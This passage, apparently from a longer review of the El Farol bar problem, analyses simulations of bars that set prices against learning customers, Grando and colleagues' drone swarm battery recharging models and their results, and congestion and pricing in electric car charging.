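There were also four kinds of bar. The first kept its price at 10. The second forecast demand by regression, and the third used a Gaussian process, which also estimates its own uncertainty. The fourth used Q-learning to find profitable prices. Each of the sixteen pairings ran for 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, with ten random seeds. The table shows average attendance in the 1,000-round runs.

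| Agents | Fixed price | Regression | Gaussian process | Q-learning bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 5.74 | 5.74 | 5.74 | 5.71 |
| Bayesian | 2.42 | 4.99 | 3.67 | 4.87 |
| No-regret | 0.10 | 2.11 | 0.16 | 8.56 |
| Q-learning | 0.42 | 5.53 | 0.70 | 4.50 |

Heuristic agents hardly react to prices, so their attendance is almost the same in every column. The other agents mostly stay away from the bar that never changes its price, and with no-regret agents that bar makes a small loss.

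The passive bar in Polenakis and colleagues' simulation seems to have failed simply because its fixed price was too high, though they conclude that such a bar fails once its customers are sophisticated. They define total welfare as customers' gains plus the bar's profit. With heuristic agents and a fixed price, welfare was 34.13 per round and profit was 54.63, so the customers together lost 20.50. Split among 5.74 visitors, that is a loss of about 3.6 each, so an evening that cost 10 was worth about 6.4. Agents that learn from payoffs therefore had good reason to stay home. A passive bar that charged 5 might have kept them, but none of the sixteen pairings tests this.

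No-regret agents and the Q-learning bar produced the highest welfare, 42.12, but the bar's profit was 48.96, so the customers lost 6.84 per round. They would have lost nothing by staying home. In a separate check of one 300-round run, these agents came close to the payoff of their best fixed rule, which is hard to reconcile with this loss unless their options excluded never going. Customers gained most when Bayesian agents faced the regression bar, which cut its average price to 2.32. They received 32.81 of the total welfare of 41.50.

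The length of the run also matters. Attendance by no-regret agents at the fixed-price bar averaged 4.70 over 10 rounds, 0.95 over 100 and 0.10 over 1,000. Polenakis and colleagues read this as a decline that had not yet reached a floor. But if the averages cover whole runs, there were about 95 visits in the first 100 rounds and about 100 in all 1,000. Almost nobody would then have come after round 100, and the average would keep falling only because it included more empty rounds. At the Q-learning bar, the same agents' average attendance rose with run length, from 5.46 to 7.89 to 8.56, and results varied more between seeds.

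Polenakis and colleagues prove nothing about whether an equilibrium exists, is unique or is reached by learning. No-regret learners are known to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would have gained on average by sticking to one alternative. That result assumes a fixed game, whereas here the bar keeps changing its prices. In the single runs they checked, regret fell steadily towards zero against three of the bars. Against the regression bar, regret first rose, and at round 300 it was still well above its level against the others.

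They also suggest that fast learning on both sides could cause lasting oscillations, but they didn't vary the learning speeds. They didn't vary how much the agents could see either, so the simulations don't show how partial observation affects the crowd. They used ten seeds per pairing and ran no significance tests, so they treat the differences between pairings as descriptive. When no-regret agents were paired with the regression bar, the standard deviation across seeds was 2.72, larger than the average attendance of 2.11. They have not compared the model with data from real bars, restaurants or ride-sharing platforms.

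## How a drone decides whether to recharge

Since 2020, Leonardo Grando and colleagues at the University of Campinas in Brazil have published a series of papers that apply the bar problem to recharging. A swarm of drones shares one station, and each drone decides for itself when to visit.

### Why the bar problem suits drones

Battery-powered drones fly for about 20 to 30 minutes. A bigger battery adds weight, and once the battery exceeds a certain share of the drone's mass, making it bigger shortens the flight. A swarm that works for hours therefore has to recharge often, and charging places cost money. Grando's master's thesis, *Procedimento de recarga de baterias de drones utilizando simulação por agentes*, describes the task as finding an affordable number of charging places that still gives drones power when they need it.

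A central controller could assign the charging places. Grando, Galindo Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Simulation of Battery Recharging for UAVs Applications*, considered this but let each drone decide independently, because communication drains batteries faster in remote or hostile areas. They also expect the swarm's data to be safer if drones send fewer messages. Their drones might spray crops, provide phone coverage after a disaster or look for the breeding sites of mosquitoes that carry dengue. Grando, Ursini and Martins (2020), in *Drones Swarm Recharging*, assume that drones still communicate about tasks other than recharging, but leave those messages out of the model.

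| Arthur's bar | Drone model |
|---|---|
| Bar-goer | Drone |
| Bar | Charging station |
| Week | Tick, one time step of the simulation |
| Threshold of 60 people | Number of places at the station |
| Staying home | Working |
| Past attendance | Number of drones that tried to recharge in each past tick |
| Uncrowded evening | Full battery |
| Crowded evening | No charge, and a tick of work lost |

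A drone runs on a battery, so its last successful visit to recharge determines how soon it needs another. Arthur's agents have no equivalent of the battery, and they ignore their own past visits when deciding whether to go to the bar.

### One tick

A tick can run as follows:

1. Every drone loses some charge. The program draws the loss at random from a normal distribution around the average drain, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. This noise stands for differences in wind, load and movement.
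2. A drone whose state of charge (the energy left in its battery, as a percentage of full) has fallen below 0% stops working for good.
3. Each remaining drone either works or tries to recharge.
4. The program counts the drones that try. If there are enough places for all of them, each gets a full battery. If there is even one drone too many, none of them does.
5. A radio base station adds the count to the record that it broadcasts to the drones.

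A full recharge in one tick represents "hot swapping", in which the station exchanges the drained battery for a charged one and the drone goes back to work. The table shows the settings from *Agent-Based Simulation of UAV Battery Recharging for IoT Applications* (Grando, Galindo Jaramillo and colleagues, 2025).

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Drones at the start | 100 |
| Length of a run | up to 1,500 ticks |
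| Average drain | 1% to 15% of a full battery per tick |
| Lower battery limit | 25% |
| Upper battery limit | 80% |
| Memory | 10 ticks |
| Predictors per drone | 5 |
| Charge after a successful visit | 100% |
| Places at the station | 30% or 40% of the drones still working |

The 2024 version used 20 or 50 places. In 2023, Grando and colleagues had used drains of only 5% or 10%, and a successful visit added 70 or 100 percentage points of charge. Grando, Leite and Ursini (2025) later tried two values for each of nine settings, including 25% and 50% for the lower limit, in *Agent-based Simulation for Drone Charging in an Internet of Things Environment System*.

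### Two policies

The Baseline policy looks only at the battery. Grando and colleagues compare it to charging a phone when it reaches a critical level.

```
if charge <= 25%:
    try to recharge
else:
    work
```

The Charger Threshold policy adds a forecast of how many drones will visit the station, but uses it only between the two battery limits.

```
if charge < 25%:
    try to recharge
else if charge > 80%:
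    work
else:
    forecast the number of visitors with the active predictor
    if forecast < number of places:
        try to recharge
    else:
        work
```

The forecast comes from the NetLogo version of the El Farol bar problem, whose random predictors tend to underestimate the crowd. This bias probably makes drones too ready to go to the station while their batteries are still half full.

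A drone that relies only on its forecast may take a charging place when its battery is nearly full, or keep working at 5% charge because it expects a crowd. The two limits correct this. *Modeling and Simulation for Farming Drone Battery Recharging* (Grando, Galindo Jaramillo and colleagues, 2023) compared a forecast-only policy with one that added limits of 20% and 80%, and far more drones survived with the limits.

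### One drone over eight ticks

Suppose a drone starts with a full battery, loses about 15% per tick and uses a station with 30 places. The table shows the drone first in a swarm that uses Baseline and then in one that uses Charger Threshold. The forecasts and visitor counts are invented.

| Tick | Baseline | Charger Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85%: works | 85%: above the upper limit, works |
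| 2 | 70%: works | 70%: forecasts 36, works |
| 3 | 55%: works | 55%: forecasts 24, tries; 33 arrive, no charge |
| 4 | 40%: works | 40%: forecasts 27, tries; 28 arrive, full battery |
| 5 | 24.9%: tries; 34 arrive, no charge | 85%: above the upper limit, works |
| 6 | 9.9%: tries; 27 arrive, full battery | 70%: forecasts 33, works |
| 7 | 85%: works | 55%: forecasts 35, works |
| 8 | 70%: works | 40%: forecasts 22, tries; 25 arrive, full battery |

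Under Baseline, the drone works for six ticks but comes close to running out of power. If four more drones had arrived at tick 6, it would have run out at tick 7. Under Charger Threshold, it works for only five ticks and uses two fresh batteries instead of one, but its failed visit comes at 55% charge, when it can still wait. Starting early gives it more chances to recharge, but it works less and visits the station more often.

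### How many places 100 drones need

Grando and colleagues' settings are enough to calculate how many places the swarm needs, although the paper does not do so. At a drain of 15% per tick, a full battery falls to about 25% after five ticks. The noise leaves it just below the limit about half the time and just above it otherwise, so under Baseline a drone first tries to recharge after five or six ticks. If perfectly staggered, 100 drones would need between 100/6 and 100/5 places per tick, or about 17 to 20.

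The same calculation for other drains shows how the margin for error shrinks. In the third column, we assume that the station serves a drone before the drone next loses charge.

| Drain per tick | Ticks until the first attempt | Attempts before the battery is empty | Places needed per tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 or 16 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 7 |
| 10% | 8 | 2 or 3 | 12.5 |
| 12% | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 15% | 5 or 6 | 1 or 2 | 17 to 20 |

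The stations in the 2024 and 2025 versions started with 20 to 50 places, so even the smallest could meet the average demand. If drones fail at these settings, the cause is the timing of their visits.

Drones can time their recharging badly by arriving together. If each drone came every five or six ticks, independently of the others, an average of about 18 would arrive per tick. A station with 20 places would then be overloaded in about 27% of ticks. With 30 places, this would happen about twice in a run of 1,500 ticks, and with 40 places almost never.

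Yet at a drain of 15%, no Baseline drones survived even when the station had places for 40% of the swarm. Independent arrivals can't explain that, but the order of events within a tick might. Suppose the program lets a drone decide to recharge, then subtracts the next 15% before the station serves it. A drone that narrowly missed the 25% limit would first try at 10%, so it would run out of charge before it got a new battery, even if the station were empty. About half of all trips to the station would end this way, which would destroy the swarm over 1,500 ticks. At a drain of 14%, the drone would first try at 16% and still have 2% left when the station served it.

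This would fit Grando and colleagues' explanation that the lower limit of 25% is too close to a drain of 15%. It would also mean that the Baseline collapse is weak evidence about crowding. Grando and colleagues have put a NetLogo version of the model online with its output, and the code could settle the order of events.

The starting charge also matters, but the 2024 paper gives no value for it. Suppose all 100 drones started full, with a drain of 10% and a station of 30 places. They would all reach about 20% at tick 8, overload the station together, fail again at the next tick and be out of power by tick 11. The noise could not prevent this, because after eight ticks it typically separates two drones by only about 0.4 percentage points. But baseline swarms survived intact at this drain, so if the program follows the published rules, the drones must have started with different charges.

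Charger Threshold can create more demand than Baseline. At a drain of 15%, a drone is at 70% two ticks after a swap and may already try again. If every drone did so, the swarm would need 50 places per tick instead of 17 to 20.

Treating the station like the bar encourages these early visits. An empty charging place does no harm while every drone has enough power, unlike an empty place at the bar that somebody at home would have enjoyed. Suppose the station has 40 places and 18 drones have been coming. A drone that correctly expects 18 visitors again will try to recharge even at 70% charge, and more than half the swarm may be between the two limits and able to do the same. Their visits push attendance towards 40 or beyond, although the swarm needs fewer than half that many. The master's thesis treats attendance just below the number of places as the ideal, which suits a bar better than a swarm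 that needs to keep working.

### A station that charges everyone or nobody

If 31 drones come to a station with 30 places, all 31 leave without a charge. Grando's master's thesis justifies this rule by describing a full station as an overloaded system. The rule also matches the El Farol bar problem, but a real station with 30 working places could presumably serve 30 drones and turn one away.

The rule makes a large difference when drones arrive together. Suppose 100 drones start fully charged, lose 15 percentage points per tick and use Baseline, with any service coming before the next loss of charge. About 50 try to recharge at tick 5 and all 100 try at tick 6, so none gets a battery and the whole swarm is lost at tick 7. A station that served the first 30 arrivals would save 30 drones at tick 5 and another 30 at tick 6, and these 60 would then need batteries at different times.

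Under Charger Threshold, drones below 25% charge try to recharge whatever the forecast, so they cannot avoid crowding when there are too many of them. If 60 such drones share 30 places, all 60 try and all 60 fail, and they do the same at the next tick if they still have power. A random rule would do better. If each of the 60 tried with a probability of 0.4, an average of 24 would come, and the station could serve every drone that came about 96% of the time. The others would need enough charge to wait, so such a rule would work best with a threshold above 25%.

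### A station that shrinks with the swarm

In the 2024 version, the number of places stays the same when drones die, so the remaining drones have more room. Once they no longer outnumber the places, the station can't be overloaded. In the 2025 version, the station has places for a fixed percentage of the drones still working, so the number of places falls as drones die.

This change can cause the loss of the whole swarm instead of only some drones. Suppose 100 Baseline drones with a drain of 15% share 30 places, and 34 happen to arrive together. Half of the 34 have about 25% charge and half have about 10%, and about 18 other drones become due to recharge at each following tick.

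| Tick | Drones alive | Drones that try | Fixed station | Shrinking station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 34 | 30 places, fails | 30 places, fails |
| Second | 83 | 35 | 30 places, fails | 24.9 places, fails |
| Third | 57 | 27 | 30 places, serves all | 17.1 places, fails |

The crisis ends after 43 deaths with the fixed station, but the deaths continue with the shrinking one because drones that failed to recharge keep joining those that have just become due.

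A very small swarm can't recover either. If the station has places for 30% of the drones, three drones share 0.9 of a place, so even one visitor is too many unless the program rounds up. Grando and colleagues don't say why a charging station would lose places when a drone dies. The rule keeps the ratio of places to drones constant, which may make swarms of different sizes easier to compare.

### No queue and no journey

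Grando, in *Using a classical model to provide insights through Agent-Based Simulation*, lists further simplifications: recharging takes no extra time, drones do not queue, and they have no flight path. Drones move on the screen, but their distance from the station does not affect how easily they reach it.

A queue would make overloads less harmful if drones could land while they waited, since a parked drone uses little power. Grando and colleagues propose adding a queue in future work. Travel would make matters worse, because a drone must leave for the station while it still has enough charge to get there. If a full battery lasts 20 to 30 minutes, a drone at 10% has two to three minutes of flight left.

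The model does not fix how long a tick lasts, but the flight time allows an estimate. At a drain of 15%, a tick is 3 to 4.5 minutes of flight, which leaves some time for a short trip and a battery swap. At a drain of 1%, it is only 12 to 18 seconds, and the drone would have to fly to the station, change its battery and leave within that time. The low-drain runs therefore assume a much faster station as well as an easier job.

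Grando and colleagues know of no real autonomous swarm of this size to compare with their model. In *Study for Optimization of Battery Consumption for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Grando (2025) also reviewed the literature and found few practical studies of how drone swarms recharge.

### What the base station must broadcast

Charger Threshold drones base their forecasts on how many drones tried to recharge in each of the last ten ticks. They don't communicate with each other about recharging, but the base station has to count the attempts, including failed ones, and broadcast the record to the whole swarm. The abstract of the 2025 paper describes continuous service "without communication between drones and ground stations". That is true of Baseline, but Charger Threshold depends on the broadcast.

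The broadcast can be small because drones that store past counts need only one new number per tick. The same message works for 10 drones or 1,000. Drones would still use some power to listen, which the model doesn't subtract from their batteries.

A timetable like the rota for Arthur's bar would need even less communication. If five groups of 20 drones each recharged every fifth tick, drones with a drain of 15% would arrive with about 25% of their charge left, and 20 places would be enough. The operator could set the order before take-off, so the drones would need only a shared clock.

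A fixed timetable works well in this model because all drones use power at almost the same rate. It would work less well in a real swarm if some drones carried heavy loads into the wind while others hovered, because the same interval would be too long for some and needlessly short for others. Drones that respond to their own batteries could adapt to those differences, but the model's noise of 0.1 percentage points is too small to test that advantage.

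## What the drone recharging simulations found

Grando's group has tested its recharging rules in five rounds of simulations since 2020. The results show that battery limits keep drones flying, but they don't show whether forecasting the crowd at the station adds any benefit.

### Forecasts without batteries

In the earliest version, which closely followed Arthur's bar problem, each drone predicted how many others would come to the station and went if it expected room. Grando and colleagues compared three decision policies in 2020, and Grando's master's thesis, *Procedimento de recarga de baterias de drones utilizando simulação por agentes*, describes them as three ways for a drone to pick its best predictor. The thesis examines the rewards individual predictors earned and the service the whole swarm received. The settings Grando preferred kept attendance just below the number of charging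 places.

A swarm can meet that standard and still fail. If the same 29 drones came to a station with 30 places at every tick, attendance would look excellent while the other 71 ran out of power. Arthur's bar also has equilibria in which some people always go and others never do, but the people who stay home only miss an evening out.

### Adding battery limits

In 2023, Grando and colleagues tracked each drone's battery and compared two policies. In the first, drones relied on the El Farol forecast alone. In the second, they also tried to recharge whenever their charge was below 20% and kept working whenever it was above 80%.

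Grando and colleagues list the other settings in their slides. Swarms had 100 or 200 drones, the average drain was 5% or 10% per tick, the noise in the drain was 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points, and a successful visit added 70 or 100 points of charge. With two policies, that makes 32 combinations. They ran each one 100 times for up to 1,000 ticks, or 3,200 runs in all. (The paper and the slides print "25" combinations, evidently 2<sup>5</sup> with the exponent lost.)

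| | Forecast alone | Forecast with battery limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that survived | 32.53% | 89.21% |
| Time spent working | 9.35% | 66.9% |

No policy could reach 100% working time, because drones have to recharge. For example, at a drain of 10% per tick, a full battery lasts ten ticks, so a drone must spend at least one tick in ten at the station. The maximum possible working time, averaged over the four combinations of drain and charge gained, is about 91%. Drones with battery limits worked much less than that, and drones without them hardly worked at all.

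Working time was probably low because the surviving forecast-only drones, about a third of the total, recharged far too often. If the station keeps 30 places and deaths have cut the swarm to fewer than 30 drones, every visit succeeds and an accurate forecast is always below 30. A drone with no upper battery limit will therefore go to the station at every tick, which keeps it charged but leaves it no time to work.

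The 2023 comparison measures the effect of adding both battery limits at once, which nearly tripled survival and raised working time sevenfold. It doesn't measure what forecasting contributes, because drones forecast under both policies. A swarm that used the limits without any forecast might have done just as well. The study does show that the El Farol rule is a poor recharging policy on its own, which makes sense because the rule ignores the battery.

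### Baseline against Charger Threshold

In 2024, Grando and colleagues next compared Charger Threshold with Baseline, a policy that makes no forecast. They tested 15 levels of drain, from 1% to 15% per tick, with stations of 20 or 50 places for 100 drones. They ran each combination of policy, drain and station size 100 times, for a total of 6,000 runs. In May 2025, they reported the same comparison for stations with places for 30% or 40% of the surviving drones.

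The measures in the 2024 paper need some care. A run counts as finished if more than one drone is still flying at tick 1,500, so a swarm with two survivors passes, as does one with 100. A second measure, the average number of drones left, corrects for this. The third, called utility, is the share of time that the *surviving* drones spend working. Two survivors that work 80% of the time get the same utility as 100 that do, although they complete a fiftieth of the work.

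| Station | Drain of 12% or less | Drain of 15% | Time spent working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 places | almost all runs finish under both policies | Baseline finishes almost no runs; Charger Threshold finishes almost all, with few drones left | similar, with Charger Threshold ahead at 15% |
| 50 places | almost all runs finish under both policies | both do worse, but Charger Threshold is ahead on survival | Baseline ahead |
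| 30% or 40% of survivors | every drone survives under both policies | no Baseline drones survive; some Charger Threshold drones do | Baseline ahead, except at 15% |

At low drain the two policies keep equally many drones alive, and Baseline leaves little room to increase the time they spend working. If a Baseline drone finds room whenever it first tries, it works about 93% of the time at a drain of 5% (14 of every 15 ticks, or 15 of every 16), 88% at 10% (seven of eight) and 83% at 14% (five of six). This agrees with Grando and colleagues' statement that drones worked more than 80% of the time. A perfect policy, which recharged each battery at the last possible moment, would reach 95%, 90% and 86%, so better forecasts could add no more than about three percentage points.

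They can also lose much more than that. If a Charger Threshold drone with a drain of 10% recharges at the first opportunity below 80%, it visits the station every second or third tick and works only half to two thirds of the time. This should happen most often when the station is large, because a forecast is then more likely to be below the number of places. Adding places can therefore make a Charger Threshold swarm work less. The frequent recharging probably explains why the policies did similar amounts of work with 20 places, while Baseline did more with 50.

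### What happened at a drain of 15%

The evidence for Charger Threshold comes mainly from the hardest setting, where Baseline's performance collapses. Grando and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lower limit being so close to the drain.

The 2024 result suggests that crowding was not the main cause of the collapse. The smaller station had 20 places throughout the run, so a swarm of 20 drones could not overload it. If crowding had been the only danger, the swarm should have stopped losing drones once it shrank to that size, leaving enough to finish the run. Instead, almost every Baseline run ended with one drone or none.

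The order of events within a tick could explain this, if drones that narrowly miss the 25% limit lose their last charge before the station serves them.

Charger Threshold drones can avoid that trap by going to recharge earlier. With 20 charging places, some lasted to the end of almost every run, but few were left. If about 20 remained, they survived because there was a place for every drone, so they no longer had to coordinate or forecast well.

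That explanation doesn't cover the May 2025 version, where the station shrinks with the swarm and the survivors still have to avoid overloads. Some Charger Threshold drones survived there too. Unlike Baseline drones, they forecast the crowd, and they could start trying to recharge at 80% charge instead of 25%. Because the comparison doesn't separate these two differences, either could explain why they survived.

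Grando and colleagues also give two figures for the number of runs in the May 2025 results, 6,000 and 12,000. The settings in their table imply 6,000 (two policies, 15 drains, two station sizes and 100 repetitions). The larger figure probably comes from the doctoral thesis, for which Grando reports 12,000 runs. Four station sizes would produce that total, and the 2024 and May 2025 papers together cover four.

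Grando (2025) notes in the thesis dataset's record that three related publications also use the data. The two comparisons may therefore be parts of one experiment, and if so, their agreement is not a replication. However, the two papers describe different rules for when a run stops and for what happens to the station when drones die, which is some evidence against this. They also differ in the number of runs, but this matters little for the result, because even 100 repetitions per setting leave little doubt that the number of drones fell from 100 to none.

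### Which settings matter

In September 2025, Grando and colleagues dropped Baseline and varied nine settings of Charger Threshold, using two values for each. They ran each of the 512 combinations ten times, for 5,120 runs. All drones survived in 4,011 runs, and at least one was lost in the other 1,109 (21.7%).

Swarms that lost any drones usually lost most of them. In the 1,109 runs with losses, the median share of survivors was 37%, and in a quarter of these runs it was 8% or less. An average of about 87% of drones survived across all 5,120 runs. One would expect heavy losses from a station that recharges no drones when it is overloaded.

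To find out which settings mattered, Grando and colleagues trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts the runs by yes-or-no questions about their settings, such as whether the drain was 15%. A setting gets a high importance score if questions about it separate the runs that lost drones from those that didn't.

| Setting | Two values | Importance |
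|---|---|---|
| Average drain per tick | 10%, 15% | high |
| Lower battery limit | 25%, 50% | high |
| Station capacity | 30, 60 | minor |
| Upper battery limit | 70%, 90% | minor |
| Noise in the drain | 0, 0.1 | minor |
| Memory | 2, 9 ticks | very small |
| Predictors per drone | 2, 9 | very small |
| Drones at the start | 50, 100 | very small |
| Charge gained per visit | 50, 100 points | very small |

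Memory and the number of predictors, the two settings that control forecasting, are among the least important in the drone simulations. They can have a large effect in the bar problem, as the NetLogo demonstrations showed when memory grew from one week to ten. But increasing the drones' predictors from two to nine and their memory from two ticks to nine did not noticeably affect survival, which suggests that good forecasts were not keeping the drones alive.

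This is the best evidence so far that forecasting contributes little, but it is indirect, because forecasts from nine predictors may be no better than forecasts from two while both may still be better than no forecast.

The importance scores also don't show the direction of an effect. They show that the lower limit was influential, but not whether 50% was better than 25% or whether the limit mattered only at high drain. A quarter of the runs (1,280) combined a drain of 15% with a lower limit of 25%. Nearly all of the 1,109 runs with losses could belong to that group, which would give both the drain and the lower limit high scores. Grando and colleagues have published the model and its output, so anyone could check this by counting the runs with losses in that group.

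### How many chances a drone gets

A simple ratio explains why those two settings matter most. Below the lower limit, a drone tries to recharge at every tick, and each failed attempt costs it another tick of drain. If *L* is the lower limit and *d* is the drain, the number of attempts before the battery is empty is roughly

*L* / *d*.

At least one of these attempts has to succeed, so the drone can survive one fewer failure than it has attempts. The table shows the four combinations from the sensitivity study for a drone that starts with a full battery, assuming the station serves the drone before the drone next loses charge. The last column gives the risk that every attempt fails if each independently has a 10% chance of failing.

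| Lower limit | Drain | *L* / *d* | Attempts | Risk of running out before the next recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 1.7 | 1 or 2 | 10% or 1% |
| 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 2 or 3 | 1% or 0.1% |
| 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 4 to 6 | 0.01% or less |

Small risks add up over a long run. With a drain of 15% and a limit of 25%, a drone has to recharge about 270 times in 1,500 ticks. Even with two attempts each time, its chance of surviving the whole run would be only about 6%. With a limit of 50%, it would have to recharge about 375 times, but three attempts each time would raise its chance of survival to 69%.

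Real failures would not be independent, because an overload sends every drone away without a charge and the same drones return together at the next tick. A second attempt is therefore more likely to fail than the first. Charger Threshold drones can make extra attempts above the lower limit when their forecasts allow it, but the ratio includes only the attempts that a drone makes regardless of its forecast.

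Raising the lower limit makes drones come to the station more often. At a drain of 15%, a limit of 50% brings each drone in every fourth tick, so 100 drones need 25 places per tick instead of 17 to 20. If the station has 30 places and the drones arrive independently, it would be overloaded in about 10% of ticks, compared with about 0.1% under a limit of 25%. A higher limit gives a drone more chances to recharge but makes each attempt less likely to succeed, and the best limit depends on the size of the station.

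### Other ways to keep a swarm flying

Grando's group reviewed the alternatives in *Systematic Literature Review Methodology for Drone Recharging Processes in Agriculture and Disaster* (2025). They searched three databases in February 2024, found 2,038 records, and kept 36 studies from 2017 to 2023 that scored well on a quality checklist. Of these, 25 were about disasters and 9 about farming.

| Way of saving or supplying energy | Studies |
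|---|---|
| Planning better routes and missions | 16 |
| Improving batteries, testing endurance or coordinating recharging | 10 |
| Improving networks or sending power wirelessly | 6 |
| Optimising the drone system as a whole | 4 |

The most common approach thus reduces the energy a drone needs instead of deciding when it should recharge. Some hardware avoids the timing problem. A drone on a power cable can stay up indefinitely, but the cable limits its range. Fuel cells can keep a drone flying for an estimated ten hours, and fixed-wing drones can carry solar cells. Ground stations can also send power by laser beam or recharge drones wirelessly. A swarm can swap whole drones instead of batteries, sending up a charged drone while the drained one recharges.

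The review finds that most studies that coordinate recharging rely on communication. Other researchers have designed timetables. *An Optimal Scheme to Recharge Communication Drones*, for instance, presents a scheme for drones that relay signals, which accounts for their limited flight time and the available stations. Grando and colleagues also describe a 2018 proposal by Andrew Boggio-Dandry and Tolga Soyata for continuous flight, in which each drone assesses its own situation and chooses whether to recharge. The El Farol simulations don't include any of these schemes for comparison.

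The simulations don't account for the energy used for messages, so they can't show whether a drone saves more energy by not sending messages than it loses through badly timed visits. The review also found few real-world applications, so there is little field data to check the model against.

### The comparisons still missing

Grando concludes in the doctoral thesis that Charger Threshold is more efficient when drones use a lot of energy. The simulations support this in a comparison with Baseline at a lower limit of 25%, but Baseline with that limit performs poorly at a drain of 15%. The table shows which kinds of rule the group has compared.

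| Rule | Forecast | Battery limits | 2023 | 2024 and May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | yes | none | yes | no |
| Charger Threshold, or its 2023 forerunner | yes | lower and upper | yes | yes |
| Baseline | no | lower | no | yes |
| Random choice between the limits | no | lower and upper | no | no |
| Fixed rota | no | none | no | no |

The easiest test missing from the simulations is Baseline with a slightly higher limit, which might save the swarm without any forecast. At a drain of 15%, a limit of 25% catches only about half the drones after five ticks. A limit of 30% would catch nearly all of them at a charge of 25%, leaving enough power for one more tick even if the program subtracts the drain before the station serves them. The swarm would then need 20 places per tick, and with staggered arrivals a station with 40 places would almost never be overloaded.

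Comparing the results with a fixed rota would test whether the drones need to respond to crowding. A rota suits drones that all use power at the same rate, so a fair test would give some drones much heavier work than others.

Neither test would isolate the forecast, however. For that, the group would have to compare Charger Threshold with a copy that tosses a coin:

1. Run Charger Threshold and record how often drones between the two battery limits try to recharge at each level of charge.
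2. Give a second swarm the same battery limits, but let each drone between them try at random with the recorded frequency.
3. Compare how many drones survive and how much work each swarm completes in total, including the work lost when drones die.

The random choice works like the capacity-matching rule, except that its odds depend on the battery. Drones in both swarms would start trying to recharge equally early and about equally often, so any difference in the results would have to come from *when* they go. If Charger Threshold kept more drones alive, its forecasts would be helping them avoid crowds. If the random swarm did equally well, the benefit would come from recharging early. If the random swarm did better, the forecasts would be making things worse, perhaps by sending drones with similar predictions to the station together.

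The test would be most informative at drains of 13% to 15% and with a station only slightly larger than the swarm needs. At lower drains both swarms would probably survive intact, as they did under Charger Threshold and Baseline. None of the group's papers on Grando's publication list includes this comparison. The newest paper on the list is the September 2025 sensitivity study.

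## Electric cars: prices, shared intentions and central assignment

Grando suggests in the doctoral thesis that electric cars could use the same approach to recharging as the drones. This is still mostly a proposal, because models of car charging built explicitly on the El Farol bar or the minority game are hard to find. Researchers who study car charging call this crowding "congestion" or "herding" and usually address it with prices or communication instead of forecasts.

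Too many electric cars can arrive at one charging station, which has a limited number of sockets, or too many can charge during the same hour and exceed the power that local cables and transformers can carry. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. If 100 households each have a charger, nobody queues, but the cars can still overload the local transformer by all starting to charge at six in the evening.

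### Full stations and full hours

*Balancing EV Demand at Charging Stations using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Coulson, Shafipour and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 1,278 drivers in which 78.4% had found stations fully occupied. Unlike someone at a crowded bar in the El Farol problem, a driver at a full station can wait in line or drive to another one. Both take time, and the other station may fill up before the driver arrives.

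Malandrino, Casetti and colleagues, in *A Game-theory Analysis of Charging Stations Selection by EV Drivers*, model drivers' choice of station as a congestion game, in which how good a station is for a driver depends on how many others choose it. Their game always has a pure Nash equilibrium. A navigation service can recommend stations according to that equilibrium, and a rational driver will follow the advice because switching alone would not help. The service thus selects an equilibrium for the drivers, whereas Arthur's bar-goers had no way to settle on one.

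When many cars charge at the same hour, the problem is closer to the original bar problem, because the grid has a threshold and doesn't turn anyone away. In *Charging Games in Networks of Electrical Vehicles*, Beaude, Lasaulce and Hennebel (2015) let each car choose when to start charging, at a cost that depends mainly on the total load on the transformer. Their game, like the bar game, has a potential function, so if cars change their start times one at a time, each to its own advantage, they eventually settle. They also found that independent choice is only slightly less efficient than central control, and that the gap disappears as the number of cars grows.

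That result requires drivers to pay for the crowding. A crowded bar spoils the visitor's own evening, but a driver on a flat tariff doesn't notice an overloaded transformer. The network company pays for the damage unless it passes the cost on to drivers through prices.

Drivers also have deadlines. A car that needs three hours of charging before seven in the morning can wait at midnight but must start by four. Coulson and colleagues describe a rule by Silva and colleagues under which cars cooperate until one needs power urgently, and that car then chooses in its own interest. The drones' lower battery limit serves the same purpose.

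Some models combine the two kinds of crowding. *Smart Routing of Electric Vehicles for Load Balancing in Smart Grids* (2017) presents a game that balances the load on the grid and accounts for traffic and waiting times at charging stations.

### How a cheap hour becomes a busy one

Electricity companies often try to spread demand by making power cheaper at night. Suppose it costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour at one o'clock and 19 cents at two. Every car whose software minimises cost will charge as fast as it can at two, so a difference of one cent is enough to move all their demand to the same hour.

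This resembles the shared forecasting gadget at the bar, since everyone receives the same signal and reacts to it in the same way. Unlike the forecast, the price remains correct when everyone acts on it, because power still costs 19 cents however many cars use it. But if the company responds to the new peak by raising the price at two, the crowd will move to another hour.

*A Multiagent Approach to Variable-Rate Electric Vehicle Charging Coordination* (Valogianni, Ketter and Collins, 2015) simulates electric car charging using Dutch data on driving, household electricity use and prices. When prices changed by the hour, charging moved out of the expensive evening but created a new peak between two and three in the morning.

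### Prices that rise with charging speed

Valogianni and colleagues' solution is to charge more per unit of energy when a car charges faster. If *P* is the base price for an hour, *r* the charging speed in kilowatts and *h* the surcharge, the price per kilowatt-hour is

*P* + *hr*,

and the bill for the hour is *r*(*P* + *hr*). Raising the speed slightly adds *P* + 2*hr* to the bill for each extra kilowatt. A car pays least overall when this figure is equal in all the hours it uses, because otherwise it could save money by moving some charging from one hour to another.

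Suppose a car needs 10 kilowatt-hours over two hours, with base prices of 10 and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and a surcharge that raises each hour's price by 0.5 cents for every kilowatt the car draws. The cheapest plan is to charge at 6 kilowatts in the first hour and 4 in the second, because the marginal cost is then 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in both hours (10 + 6 = 12 + 4). Without the surcharge, a car with a 10-kilowatt charger would do all its charging in the first hour.

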